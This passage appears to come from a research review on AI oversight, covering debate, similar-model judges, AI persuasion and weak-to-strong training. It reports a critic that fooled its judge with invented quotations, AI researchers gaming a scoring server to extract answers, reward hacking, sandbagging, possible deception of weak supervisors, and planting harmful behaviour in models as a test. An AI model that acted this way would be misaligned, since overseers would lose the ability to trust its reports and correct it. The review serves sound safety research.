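Kenton, Janzer and their co-authors then added a critic, the same model in a different role, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. The learner's best score rose to 74.7%, and its performance stayed near that level for much longer. Training with the correct answers produced 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the scores reached with the single judge and with the answer key. The longer-lasting improvement matters more than the two-point gain in the best score, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

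The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, and the learner fooled it sooner. Letting the learner answer the critic made up for much of the judge's lost ability, and the learner ended up almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critic. This is encouraging for ALBA's approach of using a model's own ability to strengthen its supervisor.

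But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words mostly prevented this, but also made subtle errors harder to explain. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and bluffed even with the limit. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

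Mathematics also suits this method unusually well, because a critic can often point to a false step. Showing that a research plan rests on a bad assumption would be much harder. The judge and learner were similar models, which could make supervision either easier or harder than it would be for a person judging a superhuman AI.

### Supervisors with the same blind spots

A weaker copy of a model is appealing as a supervisor because developers may understand its algorithm and have tested it for months. But it may make the same mistakes as the model it supervises. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to judge other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key, and compared the judgements with how similar the models' mistakes were.

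Two accurate models agree often even if they have nothing in common, because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues therefore measured how far a pair's agreement exceeds what their accuracy alone would produce. Their measure also takes account of how confident the models are and which wrong answers they choose. A simpler version, from earlier work on image recognition, is

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

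Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a learner and its supervisor are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions, and the supervisor correctly answers nine in ten of the questions that the learner gets wrong. Now suppose they agree on 94%, which makes k about 0.67. The supervisor then correctly answers only three in ten of the questions that the learner gets wrong. A test of the supervisor's accuracy wouldn't reveal this change, because it is still right 90% of the time overall.

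All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for the accuracy of the models being judged. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model to be right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, by 51% to 41%.

Goel and colleagues also found that leading models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If that continues, choosing a supervisor from a different company will offer less protection than it seems to. They didn't test chains of weaker copies, but copies trained with the same algorithm and data would presumably share even more mistakes than models from different companies. Similarity makes what developers learn from a weaker copy more likely to apply to the stronger system, but it also makes the copy a worse judge.

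Using a panel of different models as judges may help. Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges correct beliefs about a topic and others incorrect ones, let them read a debate, and then had them discuss it. During the discussion, accuracy fell slightly, from 51% to 48%, in panels of seven copies of one model, but rose from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference, so using different models seems to matter more than adding judges.

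### Human judges

In the same experiments, people learned more from debates than most of the AI judges did. Carro and colleagues recruited non-experts so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate, but listening to a single AI consultant didn't help. When the researchers combined several people's judgements and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy reached 65%. Guessing between the two possible answers would be right half the time, though, so 58% accuracy is too low to justify approving a powerful AI system.

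An AI could also talk its supervisor into approving something. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders across nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

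The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still shifted people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Eight hours of coaching with the AI narrowed the debaters' gap but didn't close it.

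The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it wrote almost 300 words at a time, replied in less than a second, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The restricted version made about 12. A supervisor could impose a similar limit, much as the DeepMind researchers did with their critic. But supervisors often need a lot of information, and a short explanation can leave out a detail that would have changed their minds.

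Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. These results matter more for supervision than the contest with debaters does, because a supervisor's job is to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

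The participants, though, were members of the public discussing politics for about 14 minutes, not supervisors. Nobody argued the other side, and they had little reason to check anything. An engineer reviewing an AI's work could look up its claims, run its code or ask a second model to criticise it. Many of the questions were also matters of opinion, so persuading someone didn't necessarily give them a false belief.

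Among the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A developer could therefore have supervisors reconsider important approvals after a delay, away from the AI that argued for them. In a fast takeoff, however, a delay of even a few weeks could take up as much time as a whole round of testing.

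## How a strong model fares when trained on a weaker one's judgements

A supervisor's mistakes do less harm if the model it trains doesn't copy them. A strong model might work out what its weak supervisor was trying to reward, and do that better than the supervisor could. If strong models reliably did this, developers could accept a much larger capability gap, and ALBA's small steps would matter less.

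In weak-to-strong training, researchers train a strong model on a weak model's judgements, then measure whether it ends up nearer to the weak model's level or to its own best. People can't yet practise supervising a system far more capable than they are, so the weak model stands in for them and the strong model for the future system. The researchers know the right answers, so they can see how well the supervision worked.

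### How much of the gap the student recovers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced the method at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct answers to serve as the weak supervisor, and had it label a fresh set of examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, and used its score as the ceiling, meaning how well the larger model could do with perfect supervision.

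The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. If every question has two possible answers and the student is right wherever its supervisor is, then for every 100 questions it copies 25 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes and avoids the other 15. A student that copied all 40 would have a PGR of 0. EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment with openly available models, points out that such a student would have "succeeded" at imitating its supervisor perfectly.

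Performance gap recovered (PGR) means little when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) reports one PGR of 1,537.5%, which is possible only because the gap was tiny. A student can also have a high PGR and still make many avoidable mistakes. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 99.9%, a student with a PGR of 0.97 scores 98.7% and makes 13 times as many mistakes as it would have made with perfect supervision.

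### Why a student can surpass its teacher

A strong model can outperform the weaker model that labelled its training data if it already has the knowledge it needs and the labels indicate which knowledge to use. For example, a model trained on millions of film reviews may easily distinguish favourable reviews from hostile ones, but still need labels to identify that as the task. Even if the weaker model's labels are right only 70% of the time, they match whether the reviewer liked the film much better than they match whether the review is long. Once the strong model has learned from these labels to classify reviews by the reviewer's opinion, it can do so more accurately than the weaker model.

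A student model can also combine its own knowledge with its teacher's. Goel and colleagues ask how a student that is right 60% of the time could reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time, and they answer that the two models know different things.

It is less obvious why the student doesn't also learn the teacher's mistakes. A forum post, *Weak to strong generalization* (2025), compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught.

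Theoretical work on simple models supports this explanation. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that a student can learn the easy parts of a task from its teacher and get the hard parts from its own earlier training. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that a strong model without that earlier training fails to learn from a weak supervisor at all. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds conditions in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. It also finds conditions in which the student doesn't improve on its teacher.

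Mistakes that follow a pattern are a bigger problem than random ones. If the teacher labels every sarcastic review as favourable, the student can learn that rule as easily as any other. Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited examples, a student trained only to match the labels should copy its teacher exactly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments with language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's gain over its teacher, even when the student was much larger. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also warns against training too hard on weak labels.

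The forum post predicts that a student model will become more likely to copy its weaker teacher's judgements as the capability gap grows. It compares this to emulating an old games console, which takes a far more powerful computer than the console. Similarly, a student might need to be much stronger than its teacher to reproduce all the teacher's quirks.

### OpenAI's results

The OpenAI models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. ALBA would need 89 rounds of 20% growth to cover that range. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

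| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of a stronger student | Effect of adding intermediate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions (22 sets) | Above 0.2 even across very large gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rose | Small gain |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more across small gaps | PGR fell | Clear gain |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 0.1 | PGR stayed low | No gain |

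The worst result was on reward modelling, the task closest to real supervision. Developers train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then use its predictions to reward a chatbot during training. PGR on this task almost never exceeded 0.2, even when the supervisor and student had been trained with similar amounts of computing power.

Burns and colleagues improved the results on language questions by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they differed from the supervisor's. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The change could worsen results when the gap between the two models was small. It reduces the supervisor's influence on the student, which helps when the student's answers are right but makes its confident errors harder to correct.

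Wide gaps also made it harder to know when to stop training. Across small gaps, the student usually kept improving. Across larger ones, it often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen every example once. Choosing the best stopping point raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on language questions, but the researchers needed the correct answers to do this, which a developer may not have.

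The most encouraging finding for large gaps is that, within the range OpenAI tested, stronger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than weaker students did. The forum post's prediction may still come true at wider gaps or with more examples.

Burns and colleagues also tested a chain, with two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student. This resembles ALBA without the amplification. Simple arithmetic suggests a chain should always help. Suppose the students' ceilings are 70%, 80% and 90%, the first supervisor scores 60%, and each student has a PGR of 0.5. The students would score 65%, 72.5% and 81%. A single jump from the first supervisor to the final student, with the same PGR, would reach only 75%.

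In practice, the chain helped a lot only in chess. It didn't help at all on the preference task, so each step must on average have recovered a smaller share of its performance gap than the single jump did. This may be because the mistakes that survive the first step are the easiest for models to copy, so the next student copies them too. If so, small steps would need another method, such as amplification, to remove those mistakes.

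### Where the method breaks

Later researchers have come much closer to the ceiling on some tasks. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports PGRs of up to 1 in mathematics for some models, after improving both the labels and the questions. Throwing out wrong labels can also throw out useful hard questions, leaving the student weak on them. *Trust Functions* (2026) claims nearly lossless results from learning which of the teacher's labels to trust.

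But good results on familiar material may not carry over to new material. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that when the test material differed from the training material, plain weak-to-strong training often left the student performing worse than its supervisors. Combining several supervisors and learning how much weight to give each produced better results.

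Le and colleagues found a similar problem with reward models. They trained students with 8 billion parameters on labels from teachers with 1 to 1.7 billion, then tested them on other preference datasets of the same general kind. The training run with the enormous PGR scored slightly below zero on transfer to another dataset. Keeping the student's internal representations close to what they had been before training usually helped. Even then, one student that beat its teacher on familiar material fell 2.6 points below it on a new dataset. In a fast takeoff, supervisors would keep meeting new situations, so this weakness could matter more than the score on familiar questions.

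Further training on the learned reward could also teach a model to exploit it, as happened in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment. Burns and colleagues measured how accurate their reward models were but didn't train a chatbot against them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained to answer medical questions, with an AI checker scoring their answers. With a weak checker, the model's score on an independent test peaked at step 200, and it had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger checker, the test score was still rising when training ended. The weak checker's rate of undeserved credit also rose by about 25 percentage points, from about 39%. This happened with models of three sizes, so using a smaller model didn't make the weak checker safe.

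A student may also behave well only where its teacher can check. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) raises the possibility that a strong model could deceive a weak one in areas outside the weak one's knowledge. An average score can hide this. If the teacher can check 90% of questions, and the student gets 99% of those right but only half of the rest, the student still scores 94% overall. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) therefore looks at how uncertain the weak model is on each example, and finds that this uncertainty affects where failures occur.

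A related problem is that a model may underperform on purpose. According to *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, training with weak supervisors can stop this, but it is harder when the supervisors are much weaker than the model, and it fails if the model can tell training from real use.

### AI researchers take on the problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows programme, tested whether AI could find better training methods. It used two small Qwen models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23.

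Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace and could share findings and code with the others. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and sent their predictions to a server, which returned a PGR score. After five more days and 800 cumulative hours of work, they reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that giving each copy of the model a different starting point, such as reweighting the training data, helped. Without this, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and achieved only about three times the human score. A fixed workflow also made them less effective because it kept them from trying a small experiment before committing to a large one.

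Many of their methods used the student's knowledge to identify which of the teacher's labels were reliable. One compared each weak label with the student's prediction before training, estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong on that kind of example, and used those estimates to correct the labels. Another kept only the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the student already grouped similar text.

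The best method also worked on tasks that the AI researchers hadn't used to develop it, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training, which were much less accurate for code. OpenAI's confidence method has the same weakness, because a student's own answers can't replace supervision in a subject where they are unreliable.

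Anthropic then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, and it gained only half a point, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's summary calls this the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting one, whose PGR on the original task was 0.78. They suspect that they didn't draw out the model's own preferences well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. There is no evidence yet that the methods work on large models, though one failed trial doesn't rule it out.

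The AI researchers also tried to game the score in ways that none of the human researchers had foreseen. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and had the student choose it without consulting the teacher. For coding problems, the AI ran the programs to see whether they worked. It also found a way to extract correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR rose. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified the cheating entries.

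Even when developing the honest methods, the AI researchers had an advantage that human supervisors of a more capable AI would lack. They could submit unlimited attempts and see from each score how close they were to the correct answers. The 0.97 therefore shows that a good method exists for this pair of models, but not that anyone could have found it without an answer key. A developer could look for a method on tasks with known answers and then use it on tasks without them, as the mathematics result suggests, but could not tell whether the PGR on the new task was 0.94, 0.47 or below zero.

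### How well a small model stands in for people

A strong model may copy people's mistakes more easily than a small model's. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human writing. A student trained on text in which millions of people make the same mistake can easily reproduce it. The students in their experiments would have learned much less about how a small language model goes wrong, which may partly explain why the stronger ones copied fewer errors.

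Human mistakes also tend to follow patterns. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) attributes errors under weak supervision to faulty reasoning and social bias rather than chance. Methods designed for random errors may not remove these errors.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use reliable labels only on easy questions, or no labels at all, in cases where something other than the truth stands out to the model. When the task was to sort political statements by factual accuracy, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. No method reliably handled all the difficulties the researchers introduced. If "what people believe" is easier for a model to pick out than "what is true", flawed human labels could teach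 it to track what people believe.

The models may also have had an easier task than future systems will. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their student models' initial training probably included human discussions of many of the test questions. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in human writing, so it might be harder to draw out. They tested this on a small scale by having an old image-recognition model label pictures for a newer one that had never seen any labels. The newer model still did much better than its teacher. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) used similar image models and found that success depended on the size of the gap between teacher and student.

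*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that used people as the weak supervisors, on a task at which language models are far better than people. Five people labelled 48 examples, and only 53.8% of their labels were right. Prompting a model with these examples failed to bring out its full ability. The experiment tested prompting rather than training, so a model trained on a larger set of human labels might do better.

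Recovering an ability is also different from giving a system the aims people intend. The same paper asked a model to choose between pairs of poems when the supposed owner of the system liked only poems that mentioned the sun. A method that used no labels did no better than guessing, because the model could not infer this preference from its knowledge of good poetry. Most human values aren't so arbitrary, and a capable model's training data contains a great deal about them. But a model can accurately describe what people want without having those aims itself. PGR measures only performance, so a student that gave perfect answers while waiting for a chance to escape would still have a PGR of 1.

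### What would show that a large gap is tolerable

A convincing experiment would have the same people supervise steadily stronger student models on questions that only specialists could answer. The developers wouldn't see the specialists' answers until they had settled on a training method. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show for a simple class of models that unlabelled examples can't reveal which of a supervisor's errors the student will inherit, but that a limited number of correct labels can. So developers might need specialists to check only a small sample.

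The most useful measure would be how often the student is wrong on questions that its supervisor also gets wrong. If that rate stayed level or fell as the students' training compute rose ten-thousandfold, a large gap between student and supervisor would be tolerable for the kind of work tested. This would have to hold on unfamiliar material, and after the student had trained at length against a reward model built from the supervisors' judgements. If the rate fell at first and then rose, developers could use the turning point to judge how large a gap to allow.

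To test aims as well as ability, researchers could secretly train some students to give harmful answers whenever a supervisor seemed unable to check them, then see whether weak-to-strong training removed this behaviour. To be 95% confident that a student misbehaves less than once in a thousand opportunities, they would need about 3,000 independent tests with no failures, and the student would have to be unable to tell the tests from real use.
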